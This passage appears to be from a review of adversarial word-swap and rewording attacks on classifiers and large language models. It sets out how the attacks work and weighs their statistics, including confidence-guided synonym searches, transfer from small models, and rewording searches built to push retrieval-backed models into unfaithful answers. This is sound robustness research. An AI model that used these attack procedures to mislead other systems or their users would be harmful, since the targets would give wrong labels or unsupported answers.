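Researchers can also tune an attack to produce texts that people judge equivalent to the originals. In *PromptRobust* (2023), five volunteers compared 100 altered instructions for language models with the unaltered versions. After the researchers adjusted each attack's settings, the volunteers judged at least 85% of the altered instructions equivalent.

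### Rating one swap at a time

Hauser and colleagues had people judge single replacements rather than whole texts. They took 100 word pairs from each of four attacks and asked ten workers per pair whether replacing the first word with the second generally preserves a sentence's meaning. For another 100 replacements per attack, five workers saw the changed word highlighted in a short stretch of text. The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

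One of the four attacks, BAE, also takes its candidates from BERT but demands a much higher sentence similarity than BERT-Attack does.

| Attack | Average rating, words alone (1–7) | Average rating, in context (1–7) | Rated above 5 in context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24 |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7 |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3 |

A score of 5 means "somewhat agree", so even TextFooler's substitutions mostly fall short of a lenient standard. A word can fit a sentence perfectly and still change its meaning, which may be why BAE did worst despite its strict sentence filter.

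In a trial run, many workers agreed that swapping "good" for "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. Hauser and colleagues then added an explanation for workers and rejected those who gave strange answers to test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch".

From these ratings they estimated how many successful attacks are valid, meaning that every swap in the text is acceptable. If q is the share of single swaps that people accept and p(i) the share of attacks that change i words, then

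share of valid attacks ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, and a text with three swaps has a 1.4% chance (0.24³). Averaged over the numbers of words the attacks actually changed, about 4% of TextFooler's successes and about 1% of BAE's came out as valid. The paper's headline claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning comes from these averages.

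I̲t is a shaky number, because the formula treats the swaps in a text as independent.

Hauser and colleagues expect the true share of invalid attacks to be even higher than their estimate of 96% to 99%, since people are less likely to accept a text with several changes. But good swaps may also cluster in the same texts, which would lower the share. In the extreme case, where 24% of the texts contained only good swaps and the rest only bad ones, 24% of the attacks would be valid. The ratings of single swaps are solid evidence, but the estimate for whole attacks is extrapolated from them.

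### Checking the swaps against a dictionary

PWWS's score fell by more than a point when people saw its substitutions in context. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) attribute the drop to PWWS ignoring how WordNet groups synonyms by sense.

One example is a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and WordNet's only other word for that sense is "commend". When a travel agent recommends staying at home, the word means to push for something, and its synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". The PWWS attack treats all three synonyms as candidate replacements, so the review may become "I highly urge it".

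Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier of AG News stories. The attacks had swapped 26,600 words:

- 5,398 (20.2%) were synonyms in the right sense.
- 20,055 (75.4%) were synonyms in a wrong sense.
- About 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense, which mostly made the sentence ungrammatical.

A program decided which sense each original word had, and its mistakes would put some swaps in the wrong group. Those mistakes would have to be very common for the true figure to be a majority rather than 20%.

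The other sources of candidate substitutes did worse. For each word that TextFooler had changed in the same news stories, Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates from each of three generators and sorted them using WordNet.

| Generator (30 candidates per word) | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Other forms of the word | Antonyms | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the adjusted embedding space | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
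| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

Even the best generator offered only one right-sense synonym per 136 candidates. Filters could make up for this by removing the other candidates, so Chiang and Lee tested them too. They measured how well word similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.98 against antonyms but only 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.43, because it rates "recommends" as more similar to "recommend" than a true synonym is. Raising the similarity threshold, as Morris and colleagues did, therefore favours changes of tense and number. Their stricter attack produced the swap of "film" for "films" in the Philip Glass review.

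Sentence similarity was no better. Replacing words with random common ones usually left the score above 0.80, and many attacks set their threshold at 0.85 or lower. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms.

LanguageTool missed most wrong verb forms when Chiang and Lee tested it. They took 1,039 news items in which it had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs in each into the wrong form, but it reported an average of only 0.97 errors. LanguageTool also found no grammatical errors introduced by Morris and colleagues' stricter attack, but that attack had used LanguageTool to filter its substitutions, so the result is weak evidence that the text was grammatical.

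### Labels, meaning and suspicion

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked people about whole texts. They recruited 378 adults, about half of them through a paid survey platform, whereas most earlier evaluations had used fewer than ten participants. The texts were more than 3,000 film and business reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine word-level attacks.

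Each participant first read five original and five altered texts in random order. They labelled the sentiment, rated how clear the meaning was, and guessed whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it. Later they saw four altered texts beside their originals and rated how well the meaning was preserved, with 1 for "no", 2 for "somehow", 3 for "almost" and 4 for "yes". The average rating was 2.11.

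| Texts | Given the correct label (%) | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Suspected of alteration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8 | – | 21.4 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9 | 2.11 | 60.3 |
| Faster version of the genetic attack | 84.2 | 2.67 | 46.5 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 2.47 | 61.5 |
| Kuleshov (another greedy search) | 86.8 | 2.09 | 63.9 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 2.09 | 65.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 2.07 | 63.9 |
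| BAE | 55.4 | 1.7 | 50.6 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that people gave 28% of the altered texts the wrong label, but people also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the attacks are responsible for about 17 of the 28 percentage points. For four of the nine attacks, including TextFooler, the difference in error rate from the originals was not statistically significant.

Participants said 40.6% of the altered texts contained new grammatical errors, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. They suspected 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear" and 26% of those they rated "very clear", but grammar didn't explain their suspicions.

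Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) present *TCAB*, a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks. They tested only whether attacked texts kept their original labels, which they describe as a narrow part of preserving meaning. Five Mechanical Turk workers rated each of 5,581 attacked texts from 1 to 5 for how positive or how toxic it was. The researchers counted a label as preserved if the median rating was on the correct side of 3, or exactly 3 for neutral texts.

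Overall, 67.6% of the labels still applied after the attacks. The figure was about 81% on each of three datasets of toxic comments, but between 48% and 52% on film reviews and tweets about climate change. In one case, an attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and the classifier correctly switched from negative to positive.

Better software might not solve this problem, because human attackers also struggle to preserve meaning. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which people tried to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing words. They changed the classifier's label in about half of their attempts, but other people found that only 58% of those texts had kept their sentiment. About 29% of attempts were therefore valid attacks, which is a low rate for people who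 understood what they were reading but shows that valid attacks exist.

### What counts as a valid attack

Chiang and Lee argue that a substitute must at least be a WordNet synonym, since even a listed synonym may not suit the words around it. Defenders of these attacks could say that this test is too strict, and Chiang and Lee admit that nobody judged the 27 or more candidates per word in the "everything else" column.

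Hauser and colleagues' ratings offer a rough check. In PWWS, 20.2% of swaps pass the WordNet test, but people rated only 13% above 5, so for this attack people were stricter than WordNet. The objection is stronger for TextFooler. Fewer than 1% of the candidates in its embedding space are synonyms in the right sense, yet people accepted 24% of its swaps. TextFooler filters its candidates, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but WordNet probably misses many acceptable replacements, even though most swaps fail by either standard.

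A more serious objection is that the formal definition only requires an attack to preserve the correct label. A review can lose half its content and still be negative. People rated the Kuleshov attack's preservation of meaning at 2.09 out of 4 but labelled 86.8% of its texts correctly. When a classifier changes its answer on such a text, it has usually made a real mistake, despite the low meaning scores.

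The same defence fails for BAE, because people labelled its texts correctly only 55.4% of the time when choosing between two labels. Reported success rates therefore need to be reduced by an amount that depends on the attack. If an attack succeeds on 90% of texts and the correct label is unchanged for 70% of those, the model has erred on about 63% of all the texts.

The defence also depends on how coarse the labels are. Changing one word can change whether a factual claim is true. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that human evaluators judged 7% of its attacks on a fact-checking model to have preserved the meaning, 63% to have changed it and 30% to be nonsense. These figures are probably close to a worst case, because the attack could delete words as well as replace them, and nearly all the texts in that sample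 targeted a model that had been hardened against attacks.

Some attackers can ignore fluency. Morris and colleagues mention people who share illegal PDFs, whose readers know that someone has altered the file and don't mind. Someone posting abuse may not mind clumsy wording either, if the insult gets past the filter, and TCAB's 81% suggests that it would usually still be an insult. The findings on grammar and suspicion don't matter for these attackers, but the findings on labels still do, because a post that no longer reads as an insult is useless to the person who posted it.

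Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that unnatural texts are no real threat in fake news and phishing, which have to convince a reader. Their example is an altered fake news story about a "Donald Hobo". They also accept that the right criteria depend on the attacker's situation. Length is part of that situation, and their texts had at most 50 words. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested readers on whole scientific papers. The readers knew that a paper had been attacked and had to point to the altered paragraph, but synonym swaps were still hard to find.

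### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model instead. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, ran five attacks that rely only on BERT's output labels, including the one by Maheshwary and colleagues. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, labelled the altered texts, and ten volunteers also labelled texts from the same attacks.

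On MR, GPT-4o gave 60.6% to 66.2% of the texts their original label, depending on the attack, and the volunteers gave 62.8% to 70.4% of them their original label. On IMDB, the two differed by at most 3.4 percentage points on each attack. On both datasets, GPT-4o and the volunteers gave the original label least often to texts from Maheshwary and colleagues' attack. But they judged texts made under different query limits, so the comparison shows only that their averages are close, not whether they agree about particular texts.

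Two other papers compared judgements item by item. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a model scored how far sets of five answers agreed in meaning. Its score matched two experts' consensus on 66 of 100 sets and was within one point on 91. These were free answers. Word swaps may be harder to judge because the two texts look almost identical. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its judge of equivalence scored 0.68 and 0.64 against two people, who scored 0.63 against each other.

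Agreement between people is the right standard of comparison, but studies often leave it out. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examined model judges on three software-engineering benchmarks. The original studies had compared each judge with a single label pooled from several people. When the researchers instead compared each judge with a held-out person, the best judges scored below the human baseline overall. The same could easily happen with judgements of meaning, because only about half of Morris and colleagues' workers chose the most common answer.

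Model judges can also be too lenient. *YESciEval* (2025) reports that Llama 8B, a small open model, scored deliberately corrupted scientific answers too generously. A judge like that would accept many bad substitutions and inflate the attack's success rate. Model judges may also be vulnerable to the attack themselves. When Guo and colleagues attacked a GPT-4o model directly, synonym swaps changed its label on 71.7% of the MR reviews.

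## Attack experiments on large language models

Researchers have since tried these searches on language models with billions of parameters. Many of these models do not return the output probabilities that TextFooler relies on. Because the models write sentences as well as pick labels, an attack can change a label, shift the score a model gives to a text, or lead the model to write an answer that its source does not support.

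### Wrong labels

Formento and colleagues replace the missing probabilities with the model's stated confidence. They first prompt the model for guesses at the label, 20 for a film review or news item and six for a yes-or-no question. In a second prompt, they have it rate its confidence in each guess using one of five words, from "Lowest" to "Highest".

A points system turns the replies into a probability. Each guess earns its label one point, plus one to five more for the stated confidence, and the total includes one extra point. If α_c is the number of points for label c, then

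estimated probability of c = α_c / Σ α_j

Suppose the model outputs "positive" twice, once with high confidence and once with medium, and "negative" once, with low confidence. "Positive" gets (1 + 4) + (1 + 3) = 9 points and "negative" gets 1 + 2 = 3. With the extra point, the total is 13, so the estimated probability of "positive" is 9/13, or 69%.

The search picks up to five words at random and tries to replace them one at a time. It takes synonyms from the same adjusted embeddings that TextFooler uses and rejects any text whose similarity to the original is below 0.84. It keeps any swap that lowers the estimated probability of the current label, and stops when the label changes or it has tried all the chosen words.

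Formento and colleagues attacked 500 texts from each of the datasets AG News, SST-2 and StrategyQA. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

| Model | Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | SST-2 | 90.6 | 72.7 | 19.7 |
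| Llama-3-8B | AG News | 61.6 | 43.1 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | StrategyQA | 60.2 | 32.7 | 45.7 |
| Mistral-7B | SST-2 | 87.9 | 71.8 | 17.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AG News | 66.0 | 40.8 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | 59.9 | 36.2 | 39.3 |

Accuracy fell most on StrategyQA, but the smaller fall on SST-2 is better evidence of sensitivity to synonyms because the model clearly could do that task. On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions it scored only 60% before the attack, and guessing alone would score about 50%. A model that knew 20% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 60%, with two thirds of its right answers coming from guesses. A few odd words could easily change a guess. The attacker also alters only the questions that the model gets right, so any change in its answers can only lower the score.

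The stated confidence seems to help the search. SSPAttack, which uses only labels and works back from a heavily altered text, succeeded on 9.7% of Llama-3-8B's SST-2 texts, about half the rate of the confidence-guided search. It also needed 83 queries per success, compared with 26 for the guided search.

Attack success depends heavily on how much the attacker is allowed to change. In smaller tests of about 100 texts each, raising the number of synonyms per word from 1 to 50 increased the success rate on SST-2 from 8.2% to 32.6%. Allowing 20 changed words instead of 5 increased the success rate on AG News from 17.4% to 33.8%.

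GPT-4o was harder to fool than Llama-3-8B. With 20 synonyms per word, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded on 14.6% of SST-2 texts, 9.2% of AG News items and 29.7% of StrategyQA questions, compared with 25.9%, 24.6% and 60.0% for Llama-3-8B. Formento and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's larger size, but the two models differ in many other ways. But another word-swap attack, by Guo and colleagues, fooled GPT-4o on most MR reviews.

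### Did the altered reviews keep their meaning?

Formento and colleagues count an attack as a success if the label changes and the text passes the similarity filter. Their main example is a review that describes a film as "laced with humor" but "a refreshingly serious look at young women". Llama-3-8B labelled it positive, with an estimated 13% probability of "negative". Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raised that probability to 33%. Replacing "look" with "heed" raised it to 78% and changed the label.

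I doubt that many readers would accept "a blithely serious heed at young women" as the same remark. "Refreshingly" was the only clear praise in the main clause. "Blithely" means cheerfully or without proper thought, and critics seldom use it as a compliment. "Heed" can mean attention, but a film can't be "a heed at" anything. A person labeling the new sentence might well have to guess, so this example is weak evidence that the model made a mistake.

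The search continued after the label changed, replacing "fanciful touches" with "awesome touches". The probability of "negative" rose to 94%. "Awesome" is praise, but the sentence begins with "although", so more praise in the first half may lead a reader to expect more criticism in the second.

Other examples show real errors. One review called a film "good enough" and predicted that it would appeal to sailors and "folks who know their way around a submarine". The attack changed these phrases to "appropriate enough" and "males who know their routes around a submarine". The English is worse and "males" excludes women, but the review is still mildly favourable. Llama-3-8B classified it as negative with an estimated probability of 90%.

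Many of the successes are probably real errors. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, people still labelled most of TextFooler's texts correctly, and TextFooler uses the same embeddings. But that study covered a different model and different texts, so it can't be used to correct these results exactly.

### Swaps found on one model and used on another

An attacker may not need to query the target model during the search. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, searched for synonym swaps using four small classifiers, two of them related to BERT. They varied how much weight each classifier had in the search to produce a range of altered texts, then sent only the ten most promising versions of each text to the target. The attack succeeded if the target mislabeled any of the ten.

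They chose the ten by swapping further synonyms into each candidate and checking that the small classifiers still did badly. A text that fools them only in one exact wording should be less likely to fool a different model. This step added little. Against BERT on AG News, it raised the success rate from 58.4% to 58.8%.

| Target model | AG News: attack success rate (%) | Yelp: attack success rate (%) |
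|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.7 | 65.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.6 | 72.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3 | 64.4 |

Llama-3-8B labelled 94.2% of the unaltered Yelp reviews correctly, so a 65.0% attack success rate implies that its accuracy fell to about 33%. An older method that ran TextFooler on a group of small models succeeded on only 9.1% of the same reviews.

Swaps that fool small classifiers may transfer to large language models because both rely on some of the same words. But a high transfer rate could also come from bad synonyms. If a swap turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, every competent model should change its label, so the swap will transfer to all of them. The success rate alone can't separate these two explanations.

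### Shifted scores

Language models also grade texts, and a substitution can change the grade. In *Adversarial Lens*, a Llama-3.1-8B model rated arguments on controversial topics as low, average or high in quality. Each test example paired a better argument with a worse one on the same topic, and the model's accuracy was the share of pairs in which it rated the better one higher. With only three grades, many pairs must have tied, which may explain why the accuracy started below one half.

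The replacement tokens came from predictions at an earlier layer of the same model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer produces a prediction. A small trained add-on, called a lens, can also convert an earlier layer's state into a prediction. The attack replaced the original token with the top prediction from layer 18 at the tenth position.

The judge's accuracy fell from 0.42 to 0.34 when it worked from a few graded examples in its prompt, and from 0.60 to 0.57 when it had been further trained on the task.

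The test had only 75 examples, so these differences could easily be chance. The standard error of the first figure is

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 75) ≈ 0.057

which gives a 95% range of about 0.31 to 0.53. The altered score of 0.34 lies inside it. If the two test sets were independent, the fall of 0.08 would be about one standard error of the difference, with a 95% range from a fall of 0.23 to a rise of 0.07.

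A paired comparison would be more sensitive because the judge saw the same arguments before and after. It requires the number of pairs that changed in each direction, but the two accuracies give only the net loss, which is about six. If six pairs got worse and none got better, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If seven got worse and one got better, the probability would be 7%, above the usual 5% limit.

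Results for other layers and positions add to the doubt. The paper gives the judge's accuracy for 36 combinations of layer and position, apparently with the same prompt. Accuracy was above 0.42 in ten combinations and reached 0.479 in two. The average was 0.41, only one percentage point below the accuracy on unaltered arguments, and none was as low as the headline result of 0.34. The paper suggests that late substitutions sometimes added a clarifying or corrective word, but random variation would produce the same pattern.

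This attack is weak by design because it inserts whatever token the chosen layer ranks highest, without checking whether the score changes. A search that tried many tokens and kept the most damaging one might do much better against the same judge.

### False answers to reworded questions

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model makes when answering in its own words. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to cause hallucinations by rewording whole questions. They used 347 multiple-choice questions from 16 subjects in MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, and kept only questions on which every main target model already favoured the right answer.

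The search aims to make the model begin its answer with the letter of one particular wrong option, the most likely one:

1. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, writes three rewordings of each current version of the question.
2. The search keeps those that make the wrong letter more probable than the best version so far.
3. A second model, GPT-4.1-Mini, compares each survivor with the original question and rejects it if the meaning differs.
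4. The three most damaging versions go into the next round, for up to 30 rounds.

The attack requires grey-box access because its search uses the probability that the model assigns to the letter of a wrong answer. An attack counts as a success only if the model picks a wrong option and then gives an explanation that a third model, GPT-4.1, classifies as false or unfaithful to the question.

One original question asked for p in 24 = 2p. The reworded version was "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" The target model chose 8, and its output included the chain "24/2=12/2=6/1=8" and the claim that doubling 8 gives 24.

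The target models' output was partly random, so Liang and colleagues asked each question up to 30 times and recorded whether at least one reply was a success. They did the same with the unaltered questions. The figures below are averages across the 16 subjects. They tested GPT-4 on only the first 30% of the questions.

| Target model | Unaltered: 1 / 10 / 30 tries (%) | Reworded: 1 / 10 / 30 tries (%) |
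|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7 / 34 / 56 | 29 / 70 / 83 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.1 / 1 / 1 | 18 / 25 / 28 |
| GPT-4 | 1 / 4 / 6 | 29 / 32 / 34 |

The single-try column is the best guide to what one user would see. Repeated tries account for much of Llama-3-8B's 83%, because even the unaltered questions produced a hallucination within 30 tries more than half the time. The GPT models' rates, by contrast, barely rose with more tries, so most rewordings that caused hallucinations in those models did so reliably.

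Liang and colleagues report that almost none of their reworded questions changed the original meaning. But they used GPT-4.1-Mini both to filter rewordings during the search and to measure errors afterwards, so a low error rate was close to guaranteed. Two people checked a sample of its verdicts. Of the pairs it had called equivalent, one person agreed on 77% and the other on 68%. If successful attacks had the same share of bad rewordings, the single-try attack success rate against GPT-4o-Mini would fall from 18% to between 12% and 14%.

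The paper uses GCG, a gradient search related to HotFlip, for comparison. GCG succeeded on less than 10% of questions for each of three models, even with 30 tries. In that test, however, GCG added a string of gibberish to the question, which made the wrong letter less likely at the start. The result is therefore weak evidence about replacing tokens within a question.

### Answers that depart from a fixed passage

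*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, by Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, compares token swaps and rewording more directly. It covers systems that find a passage in a collection of documents and have a language model answer from it. The failure it examines is an answer that the passage does not support.

Changing a question could lead such a system to fetch a different passage, and that passage, rather than the model, could explain the result. Sharma and colleagues therefore changed only the question and gave the model the same passage for both versions.

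They also required the two questions to entail each other. A version that adds or drops a condition fails because the entailment holds in only one direction. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small Google model, applied this test to every finished attack. An attack that failed didn't count as a success, whatever the attacked model answered.

The same Gemini model judged the answers on five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the passage supports every substantial claim. An answer that failed any of them counted as unfaithful. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was also one of the target models, so it sometimes graded its own answers. Sharma and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of two people and found that they agreed to a similar degree on Gemini's own answers and on GPT-5-nano's.

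They used three datasets:

- FaithEval contains passages that are deliberately false, to test whether a model follows them against common knowledge.
- ANAH-v2 contains fairly short passages and easy questions on many topics.
- FailSafeQA contains long financial documents, including company filings with tables.

Two of the attacks replaced tokens in place. The first was an adapted version of GCG in which BERT generates replacements for the question's own tokens, a similarity filter removes some of them, and the gradient ranks the rest. The second was a simplified version of AutoDAN, which swaps in synonyms generated by BERT.

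Two other methods, PAIR and SECA, reworded the whole question. In PAIR, a language model rewrote the question repeatedly, using the judges' scores as feedback. SECA was adapted to free-form answers. A fifth method, SRA, kept the question intact and added up to three tokens after it.

All five ran on the same five open models, which had between one and eight billion parameters: three Llama 3 models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-1B. These are the average success rates across the five models.

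| Attack | Type of change | FailSafeQA (%) | ANAH-v2 (%) | FaithEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Tokens replaced in place | 9.8 | 2.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoDAN | Tokens replaced in place | 1.1 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| PAIR | Question reworded | 15.1 | 16.0 | 31.0 |
| SECA | Question reworded | 31.9 | 22.9 | 48.6 |
| SRA | Tokens added at the end | 45.4 | 29.9 | 65.2 |

The two in-place swaps succeeded on between 0% and 27.3% of the questions that a model had first answered faithfully. SECA beat both in all 15 combinations of model and dataset.

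Sharma and colleagues also attacked five commercial models through their public interfaces. They used only PAIR and a version of SECA that needs no probabilities. SECA's success rates were:

| Target model | FailSafeQA (%) | ANAH-v2 (%) | FaithEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 16.0 | 14.0 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 25.0 | 22.0 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.0 | 24.0 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5-chat | 16.3 | 10.0 | 56.8 |
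| MiniMax-M2.1 | 51.1 | 40.0 | 57.1 |

### How to read the 70% figure

GPT-5-mini's 70.3%, the highest rate for a commercial model, comes from FaithEval, the dataset of false passages. Its rate on the other two datasets was about 25%. An unfaithful answer about a false passage may be true. For example, one FaithEval passage describes a contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils as a non-infectious disease. After an attack, MiniMax-M2.1 called the disease a transmissible cancer, which is correct but counts as a failure. Such answers are a fault in a system that must follow its documents, but they would mislead fewer people than an invented figure in an answer about a company report.

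The sample was also probably smaller than the 100 examples given in the captions. Every accuracy reported for the commercial models is a multiple of 0.02. With 100 examples, about half should have been odd multiples of 0.01, so the true number was probably 50. Many of the accuracies for the open models fit totals of 45 to 50. The figure of 70.3% matches 26 successes out of 37, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 83%. The highest rate for in-place swaps, 27.3%, matches six out of 22.

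Some of the failures were abstentions, meaning that the model declined to answer, hedged, or claimed that it had too little information. GCG, AutoDAN and the version of SECA used on the open models were all trying to produce the reply "Unable to answer". A language model sorted the successful attacks by type of failure, and one answer could belong to several types:

| Attack | Abstention (%) | Fabricated or unsupported content (%) | Misreading of the passage (%) | Faulty inference (%) |
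|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, open models | 39.6 | 6.2 | 20.8 | 18.8 |
| AutoDAN, open models | 45.5 | 9.1 | 18.2 | 27.3 |
| SECA, open models | 56.4 | 5.9 | 21.3 | 17.6 |
| PAIR, open models | 44.3 | 8.5 | 21.7 | 30.2 |
| PAIR, commercial models | 23.4 | 19.6 | 15.9 | 35.5 |
| SECA, commercial models | 22.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 28.7 |

The target phrase can't be the whole explanation for the abstentions, because PAIR didn't aim at it and still produced them in 44.3% of its successes on the open models. An abstention can also mislead, since a user told that a filing doesn't give the number of shares may believe it and stop looking. But an overall rate of "hallucinations" doesn't separate abstentions from false figures. If GPT-5-mini abstained as often as the commercial models did on average, about 54% of its faithful answers on FaithEval would have turned into failures other than abstentions.

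### Token swaps compared with rewording

The 27% for token swaps should not be compared directly with the 70% for rewording, because Sharma and colleagues did not test token swaps on GPT-5-mini. A comparison on one model is fairer, and rewording still does clearly better. On FaithEval with Llama-3.1-8B, the rewording attack SECA succeeded 60.7% of the time, compared with 24.0% for GCG and 10.7% for AutoDAN.

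The token swaps usually affected the answer. In a side test on two of the smallest models, GCG produced an unfaithful answer for at least 80% of the questions at every setting of its similarity filter. Nearly all of these successful attacks failed the entailment test. Even with the strictest filter, the test rejected about three quarters of them for Gemma-3-1B and four fifths for Llama-3.2-1B. These percentages are rough, since they are consistent with samples of only 12 to 15 questions, but human judges found the same weakness in the older attacks on classifiers.

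SECA checks equivalence during its search, while GCG uses a similarity score that takes less compute and applies the entailment test only at the end. Some of SECA's advantage may come from that difference rather than from rewording itself. A token search that applied the entailment test at every step might do better, although Sharma and colleagues considered this too compute-intensive for methods that try thousands of candidates.

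Rewording also gives the attacker more options than token substitution. Any token swap that preserves a question's meaning is a rewording, but most rewordings also change the order or number of words. A perfect search over all rewordings would therefore do at least as well as a perfect search over these swaps. The experiments measure how large the gap is for the imperfect searches used in practice.

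Some reported successes of both GCG and SECA look doubtful. GCG changed a question about "the total number of shares" into one about "the total number per share". Llama-3.1-8B reasonably replied that it could not answer, but the paper lists the attack as a success. In a SECA example, a question about the initial suspected cause of an earthquake became one about the "leading theory". The passage describes how the suspected cause changed over time, so the two questions may have different answers.

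Other errors are harder to excuse because the rewording preserves the question's meaning. GPT-5-nano correctly named five subsidiaries of a bank holding company when asked to "List all the subsidiaries", but named only three when asked "what are its subsidiary companies?" A reader who relied on the second answer would be misinformed.

When two people checked the equivalence test on a mixed sample, they agreed with 81.5% and 89.3% of the pairs the judge had accepted, so all the success rates are probably somewhat too high. The gap between swaps and rewording is large enough to remain after a correction of that size, unless the judge was much more lenient with rewordings.

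SRA's high rates don't belong in this comparison. It adds a suffix instead of substituting tokens, and Sharma and colleagues say it isn't strictly comparable. They treat the added tokens as meaningless, which is debatable. In one case, SRA added the letter "A" after the question about the earthquake. Although the letter added no facts, Llama-3.2-1B treated it as the start of a multiple-choice list, invented the other options and picked one that contradicted its earlier, correct answer.

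### Which models researchers have tested

Most of the models attacked are small or old. The searches for wrong labels covered Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and Liu and colleagues still used the first three in 2026. The experiment on scores used only Llama-3.1-8B. Liang and colleagues attacked Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters, along with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano. The newest models targeted by a search were five commercial models from 2025, in Sharma and colleagues' study.

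*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested slightly newer models, using planned changes of wording rather than searching for damaging ones. A Claude Haiku model judged an AI agent that tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the terms of service. The model judged this behaviour unsafe when the policy said "must not", but safe when "is prohibited from" replaced those words. This single case shows that such errors occur in a newer model, but not how common they are.

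None of these experiments attacked a model released in late 2026, and none set out to test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Liang and colleagues left such models out partly because the length of the reasoning varies, which makes it hard to predict where the answer letter will appear during their search. Sharma and colleagues describe their targets as smaller, non-reasoning models, which is a little imprecise because GPT-5-mini can reason before it answers. They leave larger reasoning models as an open question.

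The existing results are a poor guide to how stronger models would perform. GPT-4o resisted word swaps better than Llama-3-8B, but Sharma and colleagues found no general link between a model's size and its resistance. On FaithEval, SECA succeeded on 34.6% of questions for the one-billion-parameter Llama model, 59.3% for the three-billion model and 60.7% for the eight-billion model. The larger models answered more of the original questions faithfully, but rewording made a greater share of those answers unfaithful.

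## Planned swaps of names, numbers, drug names and code identifiers

In a planned swap, the experimenter chooses a substitution before running the model, such as replacing every generic drug name with a brand name. They apply it to a whole test set and compare accuracy on the original and altered versions. This shows how an ordinary change of wording affects the model's accuracy. A search instead tries many substitutions on each question to find the most damaging one it can.

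The two measures can differ widely for the same model. Suppose any one swap has a 5% chance of causing an error on a question that the model would otherwise get right. A planned swap would then cause errors on about 5% of those questions. A search that could try 20 independent swaps per question would cause errors on about 64% of them, because the chance that none of the 20 causes an error is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

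Planned swaps can also turn wrong answers into right ones, because they apply to every question, including those the model got wrong before the swap. The best-known experiments date from 2024 and cover models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer models have since overtaken.

### Counting changes in both directions

In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether models solve well-known reasoning puzzles or only recognise their wording. One puzzle describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. The reader must decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, although it can't be more likely than the first. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

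The researchers generated 500 new puzzles of this kind and gave the model one worked example before each. The example was about Linda in one version of the prompt and about a man called Bob in the other. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, changing Linda to Bob turned 64 right answers wrong and 22 wrong answers right, which lowered its accuracy by 8.4 percentage points.

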